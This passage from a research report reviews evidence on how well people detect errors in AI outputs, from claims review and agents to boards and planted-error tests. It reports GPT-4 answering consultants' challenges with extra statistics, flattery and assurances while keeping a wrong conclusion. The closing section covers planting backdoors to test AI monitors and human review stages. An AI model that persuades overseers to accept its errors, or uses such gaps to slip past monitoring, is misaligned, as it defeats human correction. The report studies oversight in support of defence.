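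Participants had little insight into how much they relied on the AI. Those who said they had relied on it were no more likely to have followed it. Participants also rated the two systems as equally fair. In interviews with 13 participants, Gaudeul and colleagues found that people saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

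Only 5% of the professionals had nobody reporting to them, so most were managers. But the experiment does not measure middle-management review, because nobody escalated cases to the participants or gave them figures covering many decisions. It also does not provide a hit rate, because the researchers scored earnings and patterns of choice and did not ask participants to decide before they saw the grades.

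### People and AI against the better of the two

Other experiments have also found that people would have done better by leaving the AI's answers unchanged. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to frontline review.

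On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* of 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is measured in standard deviations, so the shortfall is roughly a quarter of the typical spread in results. The shortfall was slightly larger (−0.27) when people chose between fixed options, as claims reviewers do. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task made more difference. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Results varied so much between experiments that these averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

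Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which crowd workers used an AI system that was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

These figures also give minimum rates at which people corrected the AI's errors and introduced new ones. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90% on the birds, participants had to correct at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, a hit rate of at least 63%. On the hotel reviews, they changed at least four of every 73 correct AI answers to wrong ones, a false-alarm rate of at least 5%, and they introduced more errors than they corrected.

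Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. There is a simpler reason as well. If rejecting a wrong output always leads to the right one, a reviewer improves on the AI's accuracy only when

error rate × hit rate > (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate.

A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from improving the results to making them worse as the AI system gets better. Review may still be worthwhile if misses do much more harm than false alarms.

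The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and found much the same pattern. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53). In the comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the 2024 one, so the shortfall has not clearly grown.

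Some details changed between the two analyses. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect from explaining the AI's output, dividing the work between person and machine, or the type of participant. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained its output and when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, while crowd workers gained less than other participants. These factors may not have caused the differences in gains, because the experiments also differed in many other ways. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

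*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* also challenges the 2024 result. It reanalyses the same 74 papers and argues that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. Experiments that told participants how their decisions had turned out had somewhat better results. Explanations were associated with a gain when participants also got this feedback, and with a loss when they did not. But practice alone may not help. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

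### Checking an agent's code and actions

An agent's work is harder to score than a single recommendation because an error can enter at any step. The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) deals with this by planting defects in an agent's programming work. Each participant did two rounds of three tasks, one with no defect, one with a blatant defect and one with a silent defect. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and learned how they had done after each round.

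The experiment separates three things that people often treat as one:

- Perceived oversight is how confident and thorough participants say they were, on scales from 1 to 5.
- Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to look for evidence beyond the agent's first output.
- Effective oversight is whether they found and dealt with the planted defect.

A reviewer can score well on the first two measures and fail on the third. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that their redesigned interface left people more confident in the agent when they missed an error, which is a reason to keep these measures separate.

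In their study with the aquarium passes, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not plant errors but let the web-browsing agent make its own. The twelve participants, who worked for a large technology firm and were familiar with agents, each ran three tasks at once. Leaving aside attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the final result was wrong in 16 of 31. The failures were unevenly spread:

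| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Ordering a pizza | 1 of 9 |
| Listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Working out the saving from aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to a section whose heading was visible on the screen. To catch this, participants had to notice a step the agent had skipped, which a list of its actions does not show. These figures depend on how often the agent went wrong as well as how often people noticed, so they are not miss rates. Some participants also changed their minds about what counted as a correct answer while the agent worked, and the researchers adjusted the scoring to match.

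People overseeing an agent can avoid harm without getting better at spotting it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines agents that operate screens containing dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, for example by hiding terms. Human oversight improved results, but largely because people were cautious and often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected. They had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions, and they focused on working out what it was doing rather than on judging the page. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a lower threshold for objecting than higher sensitivity. To tell the two apart, an experiment would also need to count how often people stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong.

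*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The choice of method had a larger effect on how many problematic actions people were exposed to than on their ability to correct them.

Code reviewers may also find more problems without finding more of the serious ones. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), expert developers in a controlled study found more minor issues when they had AI-written reviews to help them, but the number of serious issues they found did not increase, and they did not save time. A hit rate that counts all defects equally would have risen, so a test of reviewers should report serious errors separately.

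### Long tasks, heavy workloads and runs of correct outputs

Experiments on agents suggest why long tasks are difficult to check. In the user study in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was describing one action and carrying out another. In one case, the list of actions gave 4 July as the start date of a trip, but the screenshot showed 9 July. Participants typically waited until the end and compared the final screenshot with what they expected. Some overlooked the point where the error began because the agent kept working and they assumed it would correct itself. A longer task has more later steps that could encourage this assumption.

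Attention can also fade as a task goes on. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a study of four software engineers who became less mentally engaged as they worked with an assistant and overlooked details of what it produced. One of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants similarly said it was hard to get back into a task after failing to check something immediately.

The evidence on workload is weaker. Eight of those twelve participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, but the study had no group that supervised one task at a time, so it cannot show how many errors people missed because of the extra tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) documents that reviewers of open-source AI research code have been leaving fewer comments per line, but nobody knows how many errors that code contains.

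Although time per review is easy to record, it is hard to interpret, because a person may be fast either because the evidence is well laid out or because the agent's account sounds plausible. It therefore makes sense to measure time and correctness together, as *HANSEL* (2026) does in testing a tool for checking web agents' answers. The 14 participants used both the tool and a standard interface.

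Long runs of correct outputs are the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. In *Looks Fine to Me*, four of the six tasks contain a defect, so participants never go long without one. If a reviewer checks 100 claims a day and one contains an error, researchers would need about 50 working days to observe 50 errors. They use much higher error rates because they could not otherwise afford the experiment. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents itself weakens the abilities it requires, but a session of six or twelve decisions is too short to test that.

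### How well the results carry over to real work

High AI error rates make review look more useful than it would be in most workplaces. In the earlier example, Reviewer A catches 60% of wrong decisions and rejects 5% of correct ones. The next table keeps those rates fixed and changes how often the AI is wrong.

| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Accuracy of AI alone | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|
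| 2% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| 30% | 70.0% | 84.5% |
| Two-thirds | 33.3% | 71.7% |

The reviewer makes results more accurate only if the AI is wrong more than about 7.7% of the time. An experiment with a 30% error rate would show a large benefit from review, but an insurer whose AI agent is wrong 2% of the time would get less accurate results with the same reviewer. This calculation probably overstates the reviewer's performance at low error rates, since people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

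Using lay participants probably has the opposite effect. Crowd workers lack an experienced claims handler's knowledge of what a genuine storm claim looks like. The weaker gains for crowd workers in the 2026 meta-analysis fit this, but the Joint Research Centre's experiment shows that a professional background is not enough. Its participants worked in hiring or lending, but they had to guess from a few personal details how well strangers would add up numbers or how much they would repay in a game, so their expertise was of little use. An organisation that wants to know what its reviewers can do should test them on the type of case they normally handle.

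Artificial tasks can understate or overstate how well people review AI decisions at work. They take away background knowledge, access to colleagues and the option of phoning the customer, all of which would help a real reviewer. But they also present a clear question with a definite answer, often with all the evidence on one screen, whereas a claims reviewer may have to realise that the relevant policy document is missing from the summary. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. The software developers interviewed for it had found shortcuts that these tasks may not allow, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

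Participants in short sessions get less tired and bored than they would over a full working day, so these experiments probably overstate how well people review over a longer period. Participants also have little time to learn where a system is unreliable, which would lead the experiments to understate how well experienced reviewers do. Which effect is larger probably depends on feedback. Reviewers have a chance to improve if they find out within a week which approvals were wrong. If they never find out, they may only become more used to approving.

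Participants also know they are in a study. Someone who wears eye-tracking glasses or thinks aloud beside a researcher is likely to check more carefully than usual. The Joint Research Centre warned its participants about the bias they might meet, whereas a working reviewer would usually have to discover it. On the other hand, participants have no stake in the decision beyond a small payment, and no customer will suffer if they are wrong.

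The results apply to middle managers only when they decide escalated cases one at a time. If frontline reviewers escalate mainly doubtful claims, the manager sees a higher share of errors than they do, which is closer to the conditions in these experiments. But a frontline reviewer may already have written a note telling the manager what to look for, or pointing to the wrong problem. The experiments do not test whether a manager would notice a pattern in a weekly report, and they do not cover executives' approvals or boards' reading of reports.

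## Experiments with managers, executives and directors

Researchers have run few experiments with senior people, and most of these concern executives who take advice from AI, not executives or directors who oversee an AI system. The results are easy to misread because they involve three different abilities:

- Forecasting with AI help, as when an insurance executive asks a chatbot what storm claims will cost next year.
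- Judging an AI's output, as when the executive reads an AI-written estimate and has to decide whether it is right.
- Questioning management about an AI system, as when a director asks why the claims agent is refusing more customers and recognises a weak answer.

A person may be good at one of these and poor at another. For example, a director who cannot predict next year's claims may still notice when an executive avoids a question.

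### Forecasting a share price with ChatGPT or with colleagues

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the procedure and gives the figures. Participants saw a chart of recent prices and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the forecast in small groups without AI or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

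| | After consulting ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Up about $5.11 | Down about $2.20 |
| Forecasts with decimals, taken as a sign of overconfidence | More common | Less common |
| Accuracy compared with the first forecast | Worse | Better |

The accuracy result depends on a single event, because every forecast was for the same share on the same date. If both groups had started with an average forecast of $140, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts would have averaged about $145 and the other group's about $138. The ChatGPT group would then have been closer if the share had finished above about $141.50, so a better month for Nvidia could have reversed the result. The change in optimism is firmer evidence because it does not depend on the later share price.

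The people with ChatGPT also worked alone, while the people without it worked together, so the difference in their results may be due to discussion as much as to ChatGPT. To separate the two effects, researchers would need some people to reconsider alone without AI and some groups to discuss the forecast with ChatGPT. Çelebi adds that the version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no current market data.

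Decimals are a weak sign of overconfidence, because a participant may have copied a precise figure from the chatbot. Asking for a range is a better method. *Research: Corporate Executives Hugely Overconfident*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that chief financial officers gave unrealistically narrow ranges when they forecast the stock market a year ahead. Executives who record the error rate they expect from an AI system could likewise give a range that they believe has an 80% chance of containing the true rate. If only four of an executive's ten ranges contained the true rate, that executive would almost certainly be overconfident, because someone whose ranges were 80% reliable would do that badly in fewer than one in 100 sets of ten.

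Share prices are a poor subject for testing review in any case. *Can Generative AI Truly Democratize Investment Analysis?* (2026) collected 2,845 forecasts by Google's Gemini Deep Research of whether shares would rise or fall over a week, a month or a quarter. The forecasts were no more accurate than chance over any period. Even a careful reviewer cannot tell right forecasts from wrong ones if nothing in the available evidence separates them. A reviewer can catch the outdated policy terms in the claims example because the file contains the evidence of the error.

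Other experiments test what AI adds to managers' own thinking. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes one in which 976 managers worked on strategy with a purpose-built system of AI agents, a general AI assistant or no AI. The experiment examined their reasoning, beliefs and strategies. These may improve with AI help even if the managers cannot tell when the AI is wrong.

### Consultants who accepted a plausible wrong answer

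A trial with management consultants came closer to testing how people judge AI output, because it included a business case with a correct answer. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran it in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), using OpenAI's GPT-4, and reported it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). About half the consultants did product-development tasks that suited the model, and those with AI worked faster and produced better work. The other 373 received a case that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

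Consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. Some were given GPT-4, and some of those also received an overview of how to write good prompts. According to Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed an important point in the interviews, and the consultants using it tended to accept its wrong conclusion.

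| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average score for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Taken together, the two groups with GPT-4 were right about 65% of the time, about 19 percentage points below the 84.5% scored by the group without it. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, describes this gap as 23% worse performance, which is the drop relative to 84.5%. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

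Graders gave higher coherence scores to recommendations from the groups that were wrong more often. Executives often base decisions on papers written by their staff, and an executive who judged these recommendations by how well they were argued would have tended to prefer the less reliable ones.

The BCG Henderson Institute says that even participants who had been warned that GPT-4 might give wrong answers did not challenge its output. The Joint Research Centre's warning about discrimination also had little effect.

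The consultants were not managers, so the trial is most relevant to frontline reviewers and staff who prepare papers for executives. It also does not give a hit rate, because consultants wrote their own prompts and could get different answers from GPT-4, and the researchers scored only their final answers. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

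Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a follow-up study of how 72 BCG consultants tried to check GPT-4's answers. The consultants had to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 per consultant. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances but still didn't change its conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of arguments, including claims about how credible the analysis was.

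An organisation that counts how many questions a reviewer asks could therefore mistake a long conversation for a good check. In the claims example, a reviewer could ask the agent five times whether it had applied the right terms and get a confident explanation each time, when opening the policy document once would show whether it had. Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI systems to criticise the first one's output. The logs show why reviewers might need such measures, but not how many errors the measures would catch.

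### Executives' trust in AI advice

Several experiments have asked senior executives to respond to advice from AI. Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, gave 150 senior executives written scenarios about investing in research and development. The executives trusted advice from AI more than advice from people, and AI advice improved their opinion of the decision. Keding and Meissner call this overreliance, but greater trust in AI is a mistake only if its advice does not warrant that trust.

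Executives can also respond differently to the same advice. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* describes a study in which 140 senior US executives learned that an AI system had recommended investing in a new technology. Some invested up to 18% more than others, depending on how they usually made decisions. Some preferred to keep control, while those who tended to put off decisions were happy to leave this one to the AI. The results suggest that executives' approval partly reflects their habits, but the study had no right answer, so it can't show which executives responded best.

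The experiment that most resembles reading a report that relies on AI is about auditing. According to Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026), Cassandra Estep, Emily Griffith and Nikki MacKenzie recruited 115 financial executives, 62% of whom were chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers. Each assessed the value of a fictitious company's patent after seeing an auditor's estimate. The researchers varied whether the estimate came from a person or an AI system, and whether the company used people or AI for such valuations. They measured how reasonable the executives rated the estimate and how far the executives moved the company's valuation towards it.

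Executives told that the company used AI moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when it came from AI than when it came from a person. That changed the patent's value by about $1.05 million. Those told that the company relied on people rated the two sources almost equally reasonable. If the effect also occurs in real work, executives who already use AI may be more willing to accept another AI system's figures, even when both systems share a fault.

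These results are about acceptance, not error detection. Researchers could adapt the patent experiment to measure detection by giving half the executives a sound estimate and the other half one with a definite mistake, such as income from a patent after it has expired. They could then count how many executives reject each estimate. Comparing the results for AI and human sources would show whether the AI label makes executives worse at telling faulty estimates from sound ones or only more willing to accept estimates in general.

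### A simulated board meeting

Stanislav Shekshnia of the business school INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School led an experiment that assessed whole boards. *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) reports that it compared six boards of human executives with one board of AI chatbots. Each board had the same agenda and discussed the same business issue in a meeting planned for two hours. According to INSEAD's summary, *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, the AI board's agents followed standard board procedure and communicated through a structured memory system. Neither account identifies the business case or gives numerical scores.

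Independent human experts and AI assessors rated the boards under eight headings:

- decision quality
- how practical the decisions were to implement
- collective learning
- participation by directors
- use of facts
- fairness and inclusiveness of the process
- depth of exploration
- performance of the chair

The human boards also assessed themselves. The AI board did better on almost every measure. Assessors said the human directors kept returning to options without settling on one, made limited use of the papers they were given and rarely set concrete targets. The AI board cited figures from the papers and agreed on next steps, but was weaker on the informal and interpersonal aspects of governance.

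Testing a single AI board cannot show how much the results would vary between runs. Some of its lead may also come from its design, since software can give every simulated director a turn to speak and keep all the board papers in memory. Assessors may have scored the AI board's transcript differently if they could tell which one it was. The consultants' trial is another reason for caution, because clear, well-organised recommendations can still be wrong.

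These headings would be only partly useful for assessing a real board's review. Suppose the insurer's board committee reads that refusals have risen from 4% to 4.4%. Every director speaks, several cite the figure, and the committee agrees on a detailed plan to prepare for stormy months. The committee could score well under all eight headings and still overlook the outdated policy terms. A good score for "use of facts" would show that the directors had read the paper, and they might score well for "depth of exploration" by considering other explanations, but neither score would show whether they had found the right one.

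The assessors praised the AI board because it "reconciled discrepancies in real time", which suggests that the papers contained some inconsistencies. If researchers had planted these, they could also have reported how many each board found. They would still need to show that the scores predict performance outside the exercise. *Leadership Skills*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), describes such a check for a different test. Weidmann, Xu and Deming found that people's success in leading AI agents strongly predicted their success in leading human teams. Researchers could similarly check whether boards with high scores later find real faults sooner.

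Simulations can also score participants' results instead of their discussion. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, 344 students and bank managers, and separately OpenAI's GPT-4o, each ran a virtual car company. Players tried to raise its market value without a virtual board dismissing them. This tests how well a person or an AI system runs a company. A version in which an AI system ran the company and people served as its board would come closer to testing how well people review AI decisions.

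### Directors questioning management

No known experiment tests how well directors, or the audit committees that oversee financial reporting and auditors for the board, judge reports based on AI or question executives about an AI system. The financial executives in the patent experiment are the closest substitute, but they judged one figure and had nobody to question.

To test how well directors question executives, researchers could give a board the two-page report on the claims agent and have an actor play the executive. The actor would first blame the weather for the rise in refusals, and would give separate figures for each product only if a director asked. Assessors could record whether the directors noticed the rise, asked for a breakdown, persisted after the first answer and gave an instruction that would stop the fault. Other boards would receive a version in which the weather really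 was the cause, so researchers could also count false alarms.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than INSEAD's. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new report format raises the share of boards that find the fault from 40% to 70%. They would need about 42 boards for each format to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. With six directors per board, that is about 500 people for the faulty version alone.

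Handing directors the report also assumes that they would have received it in real life. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a chief executive with an AI agent decides whether to handle a matter alone or with the board's help. Even directors who are good at asking questions are unlikely to ask about a problem that the chief executive has kept from them. A full assessment would therefore also test what executives choose to pass on to the board.

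Researchers would need to decide whether directors may prepare with AI. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that boards mostly use it to summarise papers and tidy up minutes, and that one director asks it to argue against every proposed deal. An AI summary that leaves out a product's refusal rate could hide the fault from a director, while a list of objections might lead the director to it. Researchers could test boards with their usual tools to see how they are likely to perform at work, and test similar boards without those tools to see how much the tools help or harm.

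## Tests that plant known errors in real work

In a planted-error test, an organisation puts known mistakes among real cases and counts how many its reviewers catch. This measures reviewers during their ordinary work instead of in an experiment. Many airports do this routinely, and at least one hospital has tried it. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who examine one X-ray at a time, so it applies most directly to frontline reviewers.

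### How a planted-error test runs

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, ran such a test in an urban hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms into the normal work of 14 radiologists. An insurer could do much the same with its claims agent.

1. **Collect realistic errors.** The researchers chose 50 mammograms that showed cancer, with a range of tumour types and difficulty, and 50 from women who had no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. Some of the cancers were ones that an earlier reader had overlooked. An insurer could use old claims on which the agent applied the wrong terms, along with old claims that it settled correctly.
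2. **Place them in the ordinary queue.** Each mammogram had a fictitious name, date of birth and patient number, and a suitable medical history. The researchers added them so slowly that the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%.
3. **Keep reviewers unaware of which cases are planted.** No radiologist reported recognising one.
4. **Stop the error before it does harm.** The researchers blocked the planted cases from any official interpretation. An insurer's software would have to hold back the letter and the payment on every planted claim, whatever the reviewer decided.
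5. **Score the result.** The errors give a hit rate and the correct cases give a false-alarm rate.
6. **Give feedback.** The hospital's radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it, so they heard nothing about the cancers they missed. An insurer that wants reviewers to improve should show them their misses too, with the policy clause that settles the matter.

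Reviewing one planted error a day would take each of the insurer's ten reviewers about four minutes. A working week would produce 50 results for the team but only five per reviewer, too few to judge anyone individually.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airport security officers almost never see a real bomb in X-ray images of luggage. Threat image projection (TIP) is software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. The officer gets feedback, and the airport records the officer's hit rate, which is the share of these added weapons the officer detects. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require TIP. At many European airports, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

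Riz à Porta and colleagues found an average hit rate of 88% at the airport they studied, and earlier studies reported 80% to 90%. These figures don't establish how many real weapons the officers would find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for baggage screeners as high as 95%. That figure may include failures elsewhere at the checkpoint as well as at the X-ray screen, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on TIP scores as a measure of security.

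Officers may recognise some TIP images because they look fake. In the same study, 51 officers rated 600 images from their own airport. They judged that 34% had a visible fault or an unrealistic scenario. For example, a gun seemed to pass through a shoe, or lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. These problems affected 65% of images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the weapon inside a bag. An officer who learns to spot the fakes will score higher without getting better at finding weapons. Planted insurance claims could have the same weakness if, for example, their customer numbers fell outside the usual range.

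The airport's records also showed how often officers missed each stored weapon over a year, during which each weapon was shown about 376 times on average. An insurer that kept similar records could tell whether a reviewer scored low because they checked poorly or because the planted errors they got were unusually hard.

### Test sets for breast-screening readers

In rich countries, only about 8 to 15 of every 1,000 women screened with mammograms have breast cancer. According to *Look how far we have come*, clinical audits can take several years to collect enough cases to judge how well someone reads mammograms. Screening programmes therefore also use test sets, made up of past cases with known answers. Readers know they are being tested, so this is not a planted-error test in the full sense.

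The best-known scheme is PERFORMS, which is compulsory for people who read breast screening mammograms in the UK. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*, describe it as two sets of 60 cases a year, in which difficult cancers appear much more often than in a reader's normal work. In October 2021 the scheme added an optional set on features that do not need further investigation, because readers were recalling a growing number of healthy women. An insurer whose planted errors made reviewers reject too many sound claims could similarly add a set on features that do not justify rejection.

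PERFORMS is valuable because researchers can compare its scores with what happened to real patients. Chen, James and colleagues (2020) did this for 452 readers in England in *The Relationship between Mammography Readers’ Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test*. Readers with higher test scores tended to find more cancers in real work. Those with unusually poor test results found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, while the others found 7.9. With this many readers, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant, so the scores are better for choosing whom to look at more closely than for ranking everyone.

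Test sets may also help predict who will improve. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers and found that those who caught more of the cancers in the test tended to increase their real detections more (a correlation of 0.69). Readers who were better at correctly clearing healthy women tended to show a smaller increase (−0.53), perhaps because they were more reluctant to call anything suspicious.

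In an international study, *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025) found extremely low cancer detection in only 2.7% of participants. An organisation can give its AI system the same test. Radiology Business reports that 552 readers caught 90% of cancers in PERFORMS cases and cleared 76% of the examinations without cancer, while an AI system scored 91% and 77%.

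### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it limits what any test with many planted errors can prove. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among other objects in images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, and varied how often a tool was present. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* gives the miss rates and lists several later studies with the same result.

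| Share of images with a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Evans and colleagues found a similar difference among experts. Nine months after the hidden test ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer.

| | Ordinary work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
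| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in ordinary work, and all six laboratory readers found seven of them. The threshold *c*, calculated with the signal detection formulas given earlier, was −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in ordinary work, so radiologists were more reluctant to report cancer when it was rare. Sensitivity (d′) was also lower in ordinary work, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8, although 50 cancers are too few to be sure. The two settings differed in other ways too, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved.

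How rare each kind of error is seems to matter, as well as how rare errors are overall. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. An insurer that plants the same kind of error every day may therefore make its reviewers better at finding that kind but not other kinds.

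Some of the effect may come from haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct a response they had just made. This suggests that some misses in the laboratory were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "nothing there" key. This explanation is less convincing for the radiologists, who work at their own pace and write reports. An "undo" button would still be cheap to add to claims software.

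Other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the effect, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms.

Planted items can also change how people treat the real ones. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on a platform where 290 people competed to spot cancerous white blood cells in images. People received feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers, and none on the rest. Throughout the experiment, 20% of the images without feedback showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the images with feedback also showed them, people missed about 35–40%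 of the cancerous cells in the images without feedback. When the researchers raised the share in the images with feedback to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without feedback and raised more false alarms.

An organisation can plant errors to make its reviewers more alert, but the hit rate it measures will then apply only while it keeps planting them at that rate. Suppose each of the insurer's ten reviewers checks 100 claims a day, one of which contains a genuine error. To get results quickly, the insurer gives each reviewer ten more claims a day with planted errors, so 11 of every 110 claims are now wrong, or 10%. If claims reviewers behaved like the people in Wolfe's experiment, they would catch 84% of errors during the test and 70% on an ordinary day. Over 250 working days, the ten reviewers meet 2,500 genuine errors. Based on the test, the insurer would expect them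 to miss 400, but on ordinary days they would miss 750. With one planted error per reviewer a day, only about 2% of claims would be wrong, and the test would be much closer to normal work.

Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem either. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which students missed 51% of cancerous cells when only 10% of images showed one. Taking the majority view of seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because most of them were biased in the same direction.

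### Planted errors in the review of AI

Most of the recent tests that plant errors have assessed AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

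*Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in financial briefs written by AI and had an AI reviewer look for them. When researchers told the reviewer that 3% of the briefs were faulty, although 30% were, it looked up 7.2 fewer figures on average. This resembles the low-prevalence effect, but according to the paper, the test provides no direct evidence about people.

Measured results on human reviewers still come from experiments. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the faults, so they missed defects that caused no visible failure, yet they remained confident.

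Planting known errors to test human reviewers of AI agents is still a proposal in workplaces. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) say in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that nobody has published such a test of the people who review what automated monitors pass on. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has planted failures to test the automated monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

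Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as backdoors in code, across everything the agents do and measuring the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. At Anthropic, the monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week and people read about 50 of them, so most planted flaws might never reach a person. Suppose monitors flag 90% of the flaws, an automatic filter passes half of those to a reviewer, and the reviewer catches 80% of the ones passed on. The organisation then catches 36% of the flaws. It would have to score each stage separately to find out that the filter is the weakest.

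Another proposal tackles the question of whether planted errors resemble real ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests comparing how often a reviewer misses an AI system's own errors with how often the same reviewer misses errors planted independently:

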